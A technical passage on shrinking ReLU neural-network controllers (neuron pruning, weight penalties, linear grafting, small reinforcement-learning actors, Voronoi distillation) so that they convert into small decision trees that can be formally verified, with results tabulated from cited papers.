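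| State variables | Share of weights removed | Regions before | One weight left per neuron | Whole neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 529 | 289 | 137 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 41,449 | 6,561 | 163 |

Removing a neuron can also create a region. Suppose a second-layer neuron adds the saturated control input u to the output of a neuron that computes p + 3. On the box where |p| and |v| are at most 2, the sum lies between 1 and 5, so neither neuron switches. If we delete the neuron that computes p + 3, the second-layer neuron receives only u, which ranges from −1 to 1. It now switches along p + v = 0, and the controller has four regions instead of three. A developer therefore has to recompute the bounds of later layers after each removal.

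### Removing neurons without changing the output

Stable neurons can be removed without changing the controller's output over the state set. The following example uses the same box and a network with an output bias of −0.7.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Range on the box | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − p − v | −3 to 5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 − p − v | −5 to 3 | −1 |
| 3 | p + 3 | 1 to 5 | 0.4 |
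| 4 | 2p + 5 | 1 to 9 | −0.3 |
| 5 | p − v − 5 | −9 to −1 | 0.7 |

1. Neuron 5 is always off and outputs zero, so we delete it.
2. Neurons 3 and 4 are always on, and 2p + 5 = 2(p + 3) − 1. We can therefore delete neuron 4 if we change neuron 3's output weight to 0.4 + 2 · (−0.3) = −0.2 and the output bias to −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4.
3. Neuron 3 now contributes −0.2(p + 3) = −0.2p − 0.6. A direct connection from p to the output, called a linear bypass, can replace it. Its weight is −0.2, and the output bias becomes −1.

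Two neurons remain, and the controller is u = −1 + ReLU(1 − p − v) − ReLU(−1 − p − v) − 0.2p. (Its output reaches 1.4, so it needs a slightly stronger motor than before.) The two networks agree everywhere on the box but not outside it, where neuron 5 can turn on:

| State (p, v) | Five neurons | Two neurons and a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| (−1.5, −1) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| (2, 1) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
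| (5, −4), outside the box | 0.8 | −2 |

The first two steps follow *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020). Its algorithm uses MILPs to find which neurons are stable, meaning always on or always off, over the whole input box. It deletes the always-off neurons and merges an always-on neuron into others if its weights are a linear combination of theirs. This leaves at most d always-on neurons in the first layer of a controller with d state variables. If every neuron in a layer is always on, the algorithm folds the layer into the next one.

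Deleting stable neurons makes the conversion less work but does not make the tree smaller. In the example, the tree procedure has two neurons to test in each cell instead of five, and both networks give a tree with three leaves.

The number of neurons that are stable in the first place depends on training. Serra and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons, with and without an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. These are averages over 31 networks per row:

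| L1 weight | Test accuracy | Always off | Always on | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 30 | 29 | 141 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 62 | 93 | 45 |

The stronger penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons by more than three quarters and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This test covered every possible combination of pixel values, rather than the small balls around images considered in the robustness experiments, so it is closer to what a controller needs. The algorithm removed only the always-off neurons, because the weights of the always-on neurons were linearly independent. A linear bypass could have replaced the always-on neurons as well.

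Checking each neuron with its own MILPs took about seven minutes for networks of this size. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses a single MILP for the whole network. It searches for an input that switches as many neurons as possible into a state, on or off, that they have not been in for any earlier input. Each such input rules out some candidates for stability. When the solver proves that no such input is left, all remaining candidates are stable. For classifiers of small color photographs, this was typically 183 times faster than the earlier algorithm. It handled networks with up to five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. In large enough digit classifiers, it removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections, with no loss of accuracy compared to training without the L1 penalty.

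### Exact removal in collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu networks, which choose manoeuvres for aircraft, are much closer to ordinary controllers than digit classifiers are. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher et al., 2019) looked for always-off neurons and removed 4% of hidden neurons on average, and about 10% in the best case. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) looked for always-on neurons as well, which raised the average only to 4.2%. Over the full input domain, almost every neuron in these networks either switches between on and off or couldn't be proved to stay in one state.

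Some unstable neurons can also be removed. Lahav and Katz describe neurons whose switching affects the next few layers but cancels out before the output. A verifier finds them by comparing two copies of the network, one with the neuron's ReLU replaced by a linear function, and searching for an input on which the outputs differ. If none exists, the replacement is exact. Removing such a neuron can shrink the tree, because the neuron's switching surface disappears from the state set.

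When a controller applies the action with the highest score, the test for removing a neuron can be looser. Removal may change the scores as long as each state keeps the same highest-scoring action. The pruned controller then applies the same actions as the original, so a safety proof for one also holds for the other. In a small example by Lahav and Katz, removing a neuron changes two scores from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6, so the first action is still chosen.

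Far more neurons can be removed if a separate network handles each part of the input domain. Lahav and Katz divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight intervals, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 cells. In a sample of 50 cells, they could remove 82.5% of the neurons on average, including 12.3% whose removal changed the scores but never the chosen action. Some cells were left with a single affine map, while in another only 58% of the neurons could be removed. Dividing the domain this way makes each evaluation of the controller very fast, but it is a poor way to build a small tree, because a tree that begins with this grid has at least 32,768 leaves even if the network is affine in every cell.

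### Scoring, removing and retraining

To remove more, a developer has to accept changes in the output. The usual procedure is to train the network, give each weight or neuron a score, remove those with the lowest scores and train again to repair the damage. Some methods repeat these steps and remove a little each time. Common scores are:

- **The size of the weights.** This is the simplest score, but small weights can matter and large ones can be useless. Serra and colleagues compared it with their exact method at the same pruning ratio. Of the connections that the exact method removed without any change in output, weight size would have kept 18%.
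- **How often the neuron is on.** Xiao and colleagues replace a ReLU with zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity function if it is off for fewer than 10%. In their digit classifiers, this rule removed almost half of the unstable neurons.
- **The effect on the output.** The program estimates how much the loss or the output would change without the neuron, for example from the gradient with respect to the neuron's activation.

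None of these scores measures how many regions a neuron creates. A neuron that is on for half of the states and has a large effect on the output may have one short switching line, while a neuron with a small effect may cut through dozens of regions. A sensible pruning score for conversion would compare a neuron's effect on the control input with the number of leaves that pruning it would remove.

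### L1 and group penalties

A weight penalty during the first round of training can make pruning less damaging. The L1 penalty, λ · Σ|w|, pushes every weight toward zero with the same force regardless of its size, so many weights reach exactly zero. A penalty on the squared weights pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it usually leaves the weight small but nonzero.

A group penalty treats all incoming weights of a neuron as one vector w and adds up the lengths of these vectors:

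group penalty = λ · Σ ‖w‖, with one term per neuron

Let t be the step size times λ. A training step with the L1 penalty reduces the absolute value of each weight by t, stopping at zero. A step with the group penalty multiplies the neuron's whole weight vector w by 1 − t/‖w‖, or by zero if this is negative. For the weights (0.6, 0.05) and t = 0.1, the L1 step gives (0.5, 0), which makes the neuron's switching line vertical. The group step gives about (0.50, 0.04), which keeps the direction of the line. If the task loss does not counteract the penalty, further group steps bring both weights to zero at the same time, which removes the neuron.

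The L1 penalty removes a neuron directly only if each of its weights reaches zero separately, but it can also make neurons removable indirectly. Serra and colleagues observed that their L1 penalty made weights orders of magnitude smaller than the biases. As with weight decay, this can push a neuron's switching surface out of the input box, which makes the neuron stable, so it can be removed.

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a simple penalty related to the group penalty. In their classifiers, batch normalization also multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by a trainable scale factor. An L1 penalty on only these factors can switch off whole neurons, because a neuron with a factor of zero has a constant output. After training, they remove the neurons with the smallest factors, retrain the network and merge the normalization into the ordinary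 weights, so the final network contains only weighted sums and ReLUs.

### Verification after pruning

Guidotti and colleagues compared this neuron pruning with weight pruning, which zeroes the smallest individual weights. They trained two classifiers for handwritten digits and gave three verifiers (Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN) ten minutes per problem. Each problem asked whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could cause an error. The table shows the strongest pruning they tried:

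| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, weights pruned | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Small, neurons pruned | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Large, unpruned | 224 | 110,912 | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, weights pruned | 224 | 11,091 | 98.5% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
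| Large, neurons pruned | 44 | 19,256 | 96.3% | 18 | 14 | 19 |

Pruning neurons helped much more than pruning weights, even though it left almost twice as many weights. It also lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points, while weight pruning did not lower it. Guidotti and colleagues say neuron pruning helps more because weight pruning removes arithmetic but leaves most of the verifier's variables and constraints in place. In the solver's logs, the problems for neuron-pruned networks had less than a quarter as many integer variables as those for weight-pruned ones.

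Whether pruning removes neurons or only weights also matters for conversion. Hanin and Rolnick roughly estimate that a random network with N neurons and d inputs has N^d / d! regions. By this estimate, going from 112 to 27 neurons would divide the number of regions by about 17 for a controller with two state variables and by about 300 for one with four. Removing only individual weights does not change the estimate. Similarly, zeroing very small weights in the digit classifiers of Xiao and colleagues left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged.

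Moderate pruning often failed to help, because the number of neurons left matters rather than the share removed. With half of its neurons removed, the large network still had 111, and the three verifiers together solved one problem out of 59. The small network had 55 neurons after the same pruning, and the verifiers solved 37 problems.

Weight pruning did better than neuron pruning with a version of ERAN that propagates bounds without searching through on/off combinations of neurons. ERAN's average time on the small network fell from 2.12 seconds to 0.23 with weight pruning and to 0.40 with neuron pruning. Such a speed-up does not imply a smaller tree.

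Very sparse networks also caused errors in the verifiers. MIPVerify sometimes returned NaN values, and Marabou sometimes stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical instability and counted these cases as unsolved. Marabou's error is dangerous because a verifier gives the same answer for a safe network. The tree procedure also relies on linear programs, so it is worth comparing the converted tree with the pruned network at many states.

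### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

Instead of removing an unstable neuron, a developer can replace its ReLU with a linear function. The switch disappears, but the neuron still passes on information. If the pre-activation lies between L and U, the linear function with the smallest worst-case error is, as Lahav and Katz show,

ℓ(z) = U/(U − L) · z − L · U / (2(U − L))

and its largest error is −L · U / (2(U − L)). The error is small if either bound is close to zero, meaning that the neuron is almost stable. The first neuron of the saturated controller, with L = −3 and U = 5, is far from stable:

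| Replacement for ReLU(z) | Control input at the origin | Largest error on the box | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| z | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.625z + 0.9375 | 0.5625 | 0.9375 | 2 |

The function with the smallest worst-case error is not the best one for control, because it pushes the mass with a force of 0.5625 when the mass is already at its target. The identity function has a larger worst-case error but changes nothing where p + v is at most 1. Where p + v is greater than 1, its output exceeds the motor's limit, so the motor delivers full force, as it did before. The switch now happens in the motor instead of the controller, so a verifier has to include it in the model of the system.

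Small errors at single neurons can add up to large errors at the output. When Lahav and Katz allowed an error of 0.0001 per neuron in the ACAS Xu networks, they could guarantee an output error of at most 0.02, but they could remove almost no additional neurons. With an error of 0.01, the share of neurons they could remove rose only from 4.2% to 4.9%, while the guaranteed limit on the output error rose to 525. They note that these limits are far from tight.

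In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) remove neurons whose outputs barely vary over the input set. They account for the resulting error by adding the range of those outputs, multiplied by the outgoing weights, to the next layer's biases. If a neuron's output stays between 0 and 0.1 and its outgoing weight is 0.5, the next bias becomes an interval of width 0.05. A proof that covers the whole interval also holds for the original network. But the reduced network gives a range of control inputs at each state rather than a single one, so it can't replace the controller in an exact conversion.

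Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, replace ReLUs with linear functions and then retrain, adjusting the slope and intercept of each function along with the network's weights. Their method chooses neurons that are unstable for many images but have little effect on the output, as measured by gradients. They tested it on image classifiers that had been through adversarial training, with 300 seconds per image for verification. Pixel changes were up to 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for the other data sets. The table shows values before and after they replaced half of all ReLUs:

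| Classifier | Unstable neurons | Images proved robust | Average time (s) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 7 layers | 31.3% → 5.9% | 0.1% → 82.3% | 262 → 40 | 99.3% → 98.7% |
| House numbers, 7 layers | 10.8% → 3.1% | 16.7% → 57.8% | 218 → 17 | 89.7% → 78.8% |
| Color photographs, 4 layers | 15.9% → 5.4% | 37.4% → 50.4% | 128 → 39 | 80.0% → 74.1% |
| Color photographs, 7 layers | 17.8% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 39.1% | 122 → 43 | 84.9% → 62.2% |

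The digit classifier lost almost none of its accuracy, while the deeper photograph classifier lost more than a quarter. Replacing 30% of the ReLUs instead caused a smaller loss of accuracy, but it made verification slower for two photograph classifiers. On the original networks, the verifier had stopped early for some images because its bounds were so loose.

The choice of neurons mattered more than the function that replaced their ReLUs. In the four-layer photograph classifier, Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLUs of unstable, unimportant neurons with zero, which amounts to ordinary neuron pruning. The verifier could then prove 48.4% of the images robust and accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 50.4% and 74.1% for linear functions. Three pruning methods that ignored stability also pruned half of the neurons, but they raised the proved share for the digit classifier to at most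 12.7%.

Grafting should carry over to controllers better than penalties that stabilize neurons in small balls, because a neuron with a linear activation function never switches anywhere. Selecting neurons to graft would need a different measure of instability, which could be the number of cells of the state set in which a neuron switches instead of a count of images.

### Neurons that matter only in emergencies

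A rarely active neuron may be needed to prevent an accident. Suppose there is a wall at p = 2 and the controller has a neuron ReLU(p − 1.5) with output weight −2. This neuron does nothing in normal operation but adds a braking force of 0.8 at p = 1.9. If the mass passes p = 1.5 in only 1% of the training states, the 10% rule of Xiao and colleagues would replace the neuron with zero. The average reward would hardly change, because the neuron acts in so few states. Retraining on the same states would not reliably restore the braking.

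Pruning also damages classifiers unevenly. Serra and colleagues cite earlier work in which compressed networks lost the most accuracy on inputs that the original network already classified poorly. For a controller, the equivalent could be states near the edge of the safe set, where training data are scarce and errors are most serious.

A neuron that is off in every recorded state may still turn on for other inputs. Gokulanathan and colleagues ran each ACAS Xu network on 20,000 random inputs and found 1,069 neurons that never turned on. A verifier proved that 535 of them are always off and found inputs that turned on 15 others. It reached no answer for the remaining 519 within four hours. The states a controller visits during training would be even weaker evidence than random inputs that a neuron is always off.

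Developers can lower the risk by scoring neurons on states drawn evenly from the whole state set, with extra samples near its dangerous edges. They still need to verify the pruned controller from scratch. A proof that the original controller never takes the mass past p = 1.5 does not justify removing the braking neuron if other neurons have also changed, because the retrained controller moves the mass along different paths.

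## Starting with a small policy network

A developer can train a network that has few neurons from the start instead of pruning a large one. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns whatever its weights are, so the developer knows the upper limit before training. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from controllers trained by reinforcement learning, not from classifiers.

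For a network with one hidden layer, the B(k, d) formula turns a limit on the size of the tree into a limit on the width of the layer. If the tree may have at most 1,000 leaves, the layer can have up to 44 neurons with two state variables, 12 with four, and 9 with the 17 inputs of HalfCheetah. Reinforcement learning commonly uses two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, so it isn't obvious that training can find a good controller at these smaller sizes.

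### Why the critic can stay large

Actor-critic methods train two kinds of network. The actor is the controller. The critic estimates Q(x, u), the total future reward after applying input u in state x. Only the actor runs the system after training, so a developer doesn't have to convert the critic, and it can have any number of regions.

The critic often has the harder function to learn. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and no limits on the input, the best control law is linear, but the expected cost is a curved function of the state, which a ReLU network can only approximate, using many affine pieces.

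To improve the actor, the training program multiplies the slope of Q with respect to the control input by the slope of that input with respect to the actor's weights. Suppose the actor is u = −s(p + v) with gain s = 0.2. At p = 1, v = 0 it applies a force of −0.2. If the critic's estimate at this state is −(u + 1)², which is highest at u = −1, its slope at u = −0.2 is −1.6. The force changes by −1 per unit of gain, so the slope of Q with respect to the gain is 1.6, and training raises the gain. The actor has only one adjustable number here because the critic models the long-term effects of each force.

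Training a small network also takes much less computation than training the equivalent tree. Orfanos and Lelis compare their method with π-PRL, which trains a decision tree directly and needs time exponential in the tree's height to evaluate one state. A network with N neurons evaluates a state in time linear in N, although its equivalent tree can have 2^N leaves.

### Small actors explore badly

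According to *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021), actors can often be 70% to 97% smaller without losing reward if the critic stays large, though not with every algorithm on every task. However, in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) found that performance tended to fall as the actor shrank. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, on simulated control tasks. The critics kept two layers of 256 neurons, while the actor's two layers shrank from 256 neurons each to 128, 32 or 8.

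They then swapped the training data between small and full-size actors. A full-size actor also performed badly when it learned from a small actor's data, so the small network's limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from a full-size actor's data, especially on the tasks where shrinking the actor had reduced performance most.

Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the poor data to the critics. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating the reward. With small actors, the estimates became too low and the actions less varied, so the actor probably explored too little. Using the mean or maximum of the two estimates recovered much of the lost performance, and on one hopping task a small actor then beat the full-size actor trained the usual way. The benefit was smaller when the actor received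 images instead of measured states. This remedy suits exact conversion because it changes the critics' part of training and adds no neurons to the actor.

The smallest of these actors has 16 hidden neurons in two layers. With four state variables it could still have up to 163² = 26,569 linear regions.

### Six neurons against 32

Orfanos and Lelis went further and trained actors with six hidden neurons, which have at most 64 activation patterns. They trained on eight tasks with continuous control inputs, using critics with two layers of 256 neurons. For comparison, they trained actors with 32 neurons. Each result for their method is an average over five training runs. They tested the best policy found during each run for 100 episodes. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of activation patterns the 32-neuron policy visited in those episodes.

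| Task | Return, 6 neurons | Return, 32 neurons | Patterns visited, 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.8 ± 0.3 | −3.7 ± 0.1 | 510 |
| Walker2D | 4,797 ± 446 | 5,238 ± 385 | 340 |
| Hopper | 3,715 ± 62 | 3,749 ± 61 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,740 ± 411 | 11,428 ± 70 | 2,000 |
| Ant | 4,263 ± 639 | 5,665 ± 241 | 2,200 |
| Swimmer | 366 ± 1 | 271 ± 75 | 190 |
| BipedalWalker | 297 ± 14 | 301 ± 14 | 5,000 |
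| Pendulum | −137.1 ± 0.7 | −141.9 ± 0.9 | 260 |

The larger network raised the return by 48% on HalfCheetah and by 33% on Ant. It made almost no difference on Hopper and BipedalWalker, so the extra regions did not help there. On Swimmer the return fell by 26% and varied far more between runs. A 32-neuron network can represent any six-neuron controller with the same number of layers by leaving the other neurons unused, so the drop probably comes from training rather than capacity.

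64 affine laws may be enough for HalfCheetah and Ant. π-PRL's trees also had a depth of six, so at most 64 leaves, but they reached 10,773 on HalfCheetah and 5,680 on Ant. Unlike the leaves of a converted network, the leaves of such a tree can hold unrelated laws. In a network with one hidden layer, turning a neuron on changes the controller's gain by the product of that neuron's outgoing and incoming weights, which is the same everywhere. Six neurons therefore determine all 64 laws and the borders between them, while a free tree of depth six can have 63 different tests.

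A second experiment, on a similar running robot, relates performance to the number of affine laws an actor uses. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, trained SAC actors with one to three layers of 2 to 256 neurons and counted the different laws each applied during a 1,000-step run. Actors needed about 200 laws to reach a return of 700. Those that used at most 100 laws barely passed 600, while the largest actors reached about 800.

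An L1 penalty on the weights did not improve the trade-off between return and number of laws. With two layers of 1,024 neurons, a penalty coefficient of 0.00001 gave a return of 815 with 917 laws in a single run. At 0.0001, the actor collapsed to one law and a return of 0.8. Actors with four neurons used 4 to 10 laws, but their returns were between 385 and 429.

### Where the converted policies are not exact or not affine

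The six-neuron trees are small enough to keep every branch. For the 32-neuron policies, Orfanos and Lelis removed each branch that the network did not reach while running in the environment. A variant of the method keeps only the k most frequently used branches. The counts in the table are therefore for trees that cover only visited states. The complete trees could be far larger, since 32 neurons allow up to 4.3 billion activation patterns.

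If the tree has no branch for a state's region, it applies the control law from another region. For example, the controller that brakes before the wall at p = 2 has a braking region, but a tree built from test runs that never pass p = 1.5 has no branch for it. A situation that arises in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

A developer can still use such a tree by controlling the system with it instead of the network. A proof about the tree then applies to the real controller. But the verifier has to consider every state in the state set, including those where removing branches gave the tree a control law that nobody tested.

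The other departure is in the form of the laws, not their accuracy. Orfanos and Lelis trained the policies for Swimmer and BipedalWalker with proximal policy optimization and those for the other six tasks with SAC. Only the SAC policies have a hyperbolic tangent in their leaves, which keeps the control input between −1 and 1.

Replacing the hyperbolic tangent with clipping after training would restore affine laws but change the controller. When a law gives 1, clipping outputs 1 and the hyperbolic tangent outputs 0.76, which is the largest gap between the two functions. A developer who wants affine leaves should therefore use clipping during training too. Clipping takes two more ReLUs per control input, as in the saturated controller, and these count toward the size of the tree.

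Orfanos and Lelis also trained a pendulum network with a single hidden neuron to output the gains of a PID controller. This controller adds three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The network converts to a tree with one test and two leaves, and in one leaf the gains depend on the state. Multiplying those gains by the errors makes the control law quadratic rather than affine, so even a tree with one test can be awkward to verify.

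### Networks sized for a given number of laws

When the target is a predictive controller, its constraints reveal roughly how many affine laws a network would need. *AReN* (2019) uses this to choose the network's architecture before training. The method relies on the fact that every continuous piecewise-affine function is a maximum of minima of its affine laws. For example, the saturated controller is

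u = max(−1, min(1, −(p + v)))

A ReLU network can compute minima and maxima because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). For N laws, the architecture has M blocks that each take the minimum of up to N laws, and a final block that takes the maximum of the results. M is the number of regions in which the laws keep the same order from smallest to largest. Upper bounds on N and M are enough to size the network, because a larger network can compute the same function as a smaller one.

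To estimate N, the program considers which constraints of the optimization problem can hold with equality at the same time, because each such combination gives at most one law. With ρ constraints, there are 2^ρ combinations. A solver rules out many impossible ones without computing the control law. In tests on systems with one control input, the estimate was about a tenth of 2^ρ, and the program took less than an hour and a half for a system with more than 300,000 regions.

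This guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds them or that the tree stays small. The network's comparisons can switch where they don't affect the output. For example, the controller u = max(0, p, v) has three affine pieces but four linear regions. For exact conversion, the estimate is more useful as a warning. If it is in the hundreds of thousands, a small tree may not be able to imitate the predictive controller exactly, and an approximation is the better target.

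*Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) extends the idea by sizing networks for unknown nonlinear systems, provided that some controller can meet the specification with a margin. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends it by studying how complex a network must be to guarantee the behavior of the closed loop, which is closer to what a developer of a small controller needs to know.

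### Policies with a fixed number of linear laws

Wabartha and Pineau set the number of linear laws directly. In their HyperCombinator, a network uses the state to select one of K linear laws, and only that law determines the control input. *Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* had earlier combined a few linear policies, but blended them with smooth weights, so the resulting controller was not piecewise affine.

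Across simulated control tasks, the average score over the middle half of the results was 0.81 with 8 laws and 0.85 with 64, compared with 0.87 for ordinary SAC. The 8-law policy was at most 3% worse than SAC on 57% of the tasks. On mazes, where a four-legged robot also has to find its way, policies with 64 laws worked well but needed more training than the ordinary network, and those with 8 or 16 laws reliably solved only the easier mazes.

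These policies have few laws but are not easy to convert. The selecting network for the control tasks has three layers of 1,024 neurons, and the tree has to reproduce all of its decisions. Selection works like choosing the action with the highest score, so the procedure of Chang and colleagues would apply if the selecting network used ReLUs. However, the same 8 laws could then appear in an enormous number of leaves. The controller's output also usually jumps at the borders between laws. Wabartha and Pineau did not find that this harmed stability in their tests, but a verifier has to treat each jump separately.

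Wabartha and Pineau wanted people to be able to inspect each law, and a complicated partition matters less for that purpose. A version for exact conversion would need a much smaller selecting network, perhaps a single layer that computes K affine scores. Comparing K scores creates at most K regions, each convex, so 8 laws would need at most 8 cells. Their experiments don't include such a version.

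### Distilling a policy into Voronoi cells

Voronoi methods also divide the state space into simple regions, but they approximate an existing policy instead of training a new one by reinforcement learning. Each region has a reference point and a linear control law, and the controller applies the law whose point is nearest to the current state. With Euclidean distance, the borders between regions are flat, so linear inequalities describe every region exactly.

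*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) fits the laws to states and actions recorded from the original policy, and adds a cell where the error is too large. On the mountain-car task, the distilled policies matched the original's average return of 93.5, and the example shown has 32 laws. In a simple navigation task, where the example has 13 laws, the average return fell from 16.6 to 12.7. About one run in seven was an outlier with an average return of −8, and the agent sometimes went into a pit that the original policy avoided.

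*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) describes a second version, which adds cells where the original policy's critic predicts a low return for the action that the current linear law would choose. The table gives averages over 20 distillations per task.

| Task | Original return | Distilled return | Linear laws |
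|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

Placing the new cells at random produced about two to three times as many laws. It gave slightly higher returns on mountain car and lunar lander, but on BipedalWalker the return was only 195 with 364 laws.

The distilled controller is not equivalent to the original network, so a developer who wants to rely on a proof about the distilled controller has to deploy that controller instead of the original, as with a pruned tree.

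### Training small or shrinking later

On the two tasks where a comparison is possible, training a small network from the start gave better results than the critic-driven Voronoi method. On BipedalWalker, the six-neuron policies of Orfanos and Lelis averaged 297 with at most 64 laws, while the distilled policies averaged 226 with 117 laws. On mountain car, their one-neuron policy scored 92.8 with two laws, compared with 90.8 with about six for the critic-driven method. The first Voronoi method did slightly better there, averaging 93.5, but it used many more laws (32 in the example shown). The training algorithms differed, and Orfanos and Lelis picked the best policy from each run, so these comparisons are rough.

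Their experiments also include LM-VIPER, which trains a neural policy first and then fits a tree of depth six with linear laws in its leaves. The six-neuron networks scored higher on five of the eight tasks, with large gaps on HalfCheetah (7,740 against 3,485) and Hopper (3,715 against 2,052). LM-VIPER scored higher on Reacher, Ant and BipedalWalker. Each split in its tree compares a single variable with a threshold, which may explain why it scored lower on some of the other tasks.

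A small network can fail to learn a task by imitating a larger one. Wabartha and Pineau trained a SAC policy with two layers of 1,024 neurons on the running task and used it to label a million states with the action it would take. They then trained networks with 32 neurons to predict these actions. The prediction error fell during training, but none of the small networks learned to run properly. Training one of them on states it had reached itself did not help.

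A small network cannot copy a large one everywhere, and ordinary imitation penalizes errors of the same size equally, even if one makes the robot fall and another is harmless. Reinforcement learning weights errors by their effect on the return, which may be why it makes better use of a few neurons. However, this result comes from one task and one imitation method. Fabiani and Goulart replaced predictive controllers with networks of at most 73 neurons, so imitation can work when the target is a well-behaved control law.

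However, Orfanos and Lelis remark that on some problems it was easier to train a larger network and drop unused branches than to train a small one. The data exchange of Mastikhina and colleagues suggests a compromise that keeps the conversion exact, in which a large actor collects the early data and a small actor learns from that data by reinforcement learning before taking over collection. Using the large actor's data throughout training sometimes made the small actor worse, so the small actor should take over before training ends.

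If there is no large policy to start from, the simplest procedure is to train a policy with a handful of neurons and add more only while the return improves. The search could end at six neurons for Hopper but would be worth continuing for HalfCheetah. Repeating the training is practical at this scale, since Orfanos and Lelis's experiments with their own method took about 504 hours on a single processor.

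## What fewer regions gain in closed-loop verification

A controller with six neurons has at most 64 affine laws, but a closed-loop proof must also track how each control input moves the system to a state where another law may apply. Fewer regions can shorten such a proof greatly or hardly at all. The gain depends on how many time steps the proof covers, how complicated the equations of motion are, and whether the verifier goes through the regions one by one.

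### One linear program per region

Proofs about a single time step are the simplest case. Suppose the system is linear, so that the next state is x⁺ = Ax + Bu. In region i the controller applies u = Kᵢx + kᵢ, and the next state is

x⁺ = (A + BKᵢ)x + Bkᵢ

To prove a limit such as c · x⁺ ≤ d, the verifier finds the largest value of c · x⁺ over all states in each region. Each of these problems is a linear program, because x⁺ is affine in the state within a region and the region has flat sides. With N regions and m limits there are N · m linear programs, so halving the number of regions halves the number to solve.

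For example, suppose the mass weighs 1 and the saturated controller chooses a new force once per second. Then p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u and v⁺ = v + u. The verifier checks whether the mass can leave the box where |p| and |v| are at most 2:

| Region | Next position | Range | Next velocity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + v ≥ 1 | p + v − 0.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | v − 1 | −2 to 1 |
| −1 ≤ p + v < 1 | 0.5(p + v) | −0.5 to 0.5 | −p | −2 to 2 |
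| p + v < −1 | p + v + 0.5 | −3.5 to −0.5 | v + 1 | −1 to 2 |

The velocity stays within its limits but the position does not, since a mass at (2, 2) moves to p = 3.5. The check uses twelve linear programs, one for each of the four limits in each of the three regions. If all twelve had succeeded, the mass could never leave the box, because the same argument would apply after every step.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, prove that this kind of check takes polynomial time in the number of neurons for networks with a single hidden layer and for the architecture of minima and maxima that AReN uses. The result assumes a fixed number of state variables, and the time grows exponentially with that number.

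If the equations of motion are nonlinear, the check in each region is no longer a linear program, and an optimizer may stop at a value that is not the true minimum. When Ren and colleagues verify barrier certificates, a negative value still disproves the certificate. A positive value is not enough to prove it, so they pass these cases to dReal, a slower solver that can handle functions such as sines and exponentials.

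### Sequences of regions

Many proofs must follow the system over several steps, for example to show that it reaches a target in time. The closed-loop law changes whenever the state crosses into another region, as *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) notes. An exact method therefore splits the set of starting states along the region borders, moves each piece by its own law, and splits the results again at the next step. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) compute the reachable states this way in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, as a union of flat-sided sets.

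A controller with N linear regions can apply up to N^T different sequences of control laws over T steps. For ten steps, this limit is 59,049 sequences when N = 3 and about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ when N = 30. Halving the number of regions divides the ten-step limit by 1,024.

Few of these sequences actually occur. Suppose the mass starts at rest somewhere between p = 0 and p = 2. The saturated controller then produces only four sequences in ten steps:

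| Starting position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Steps 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
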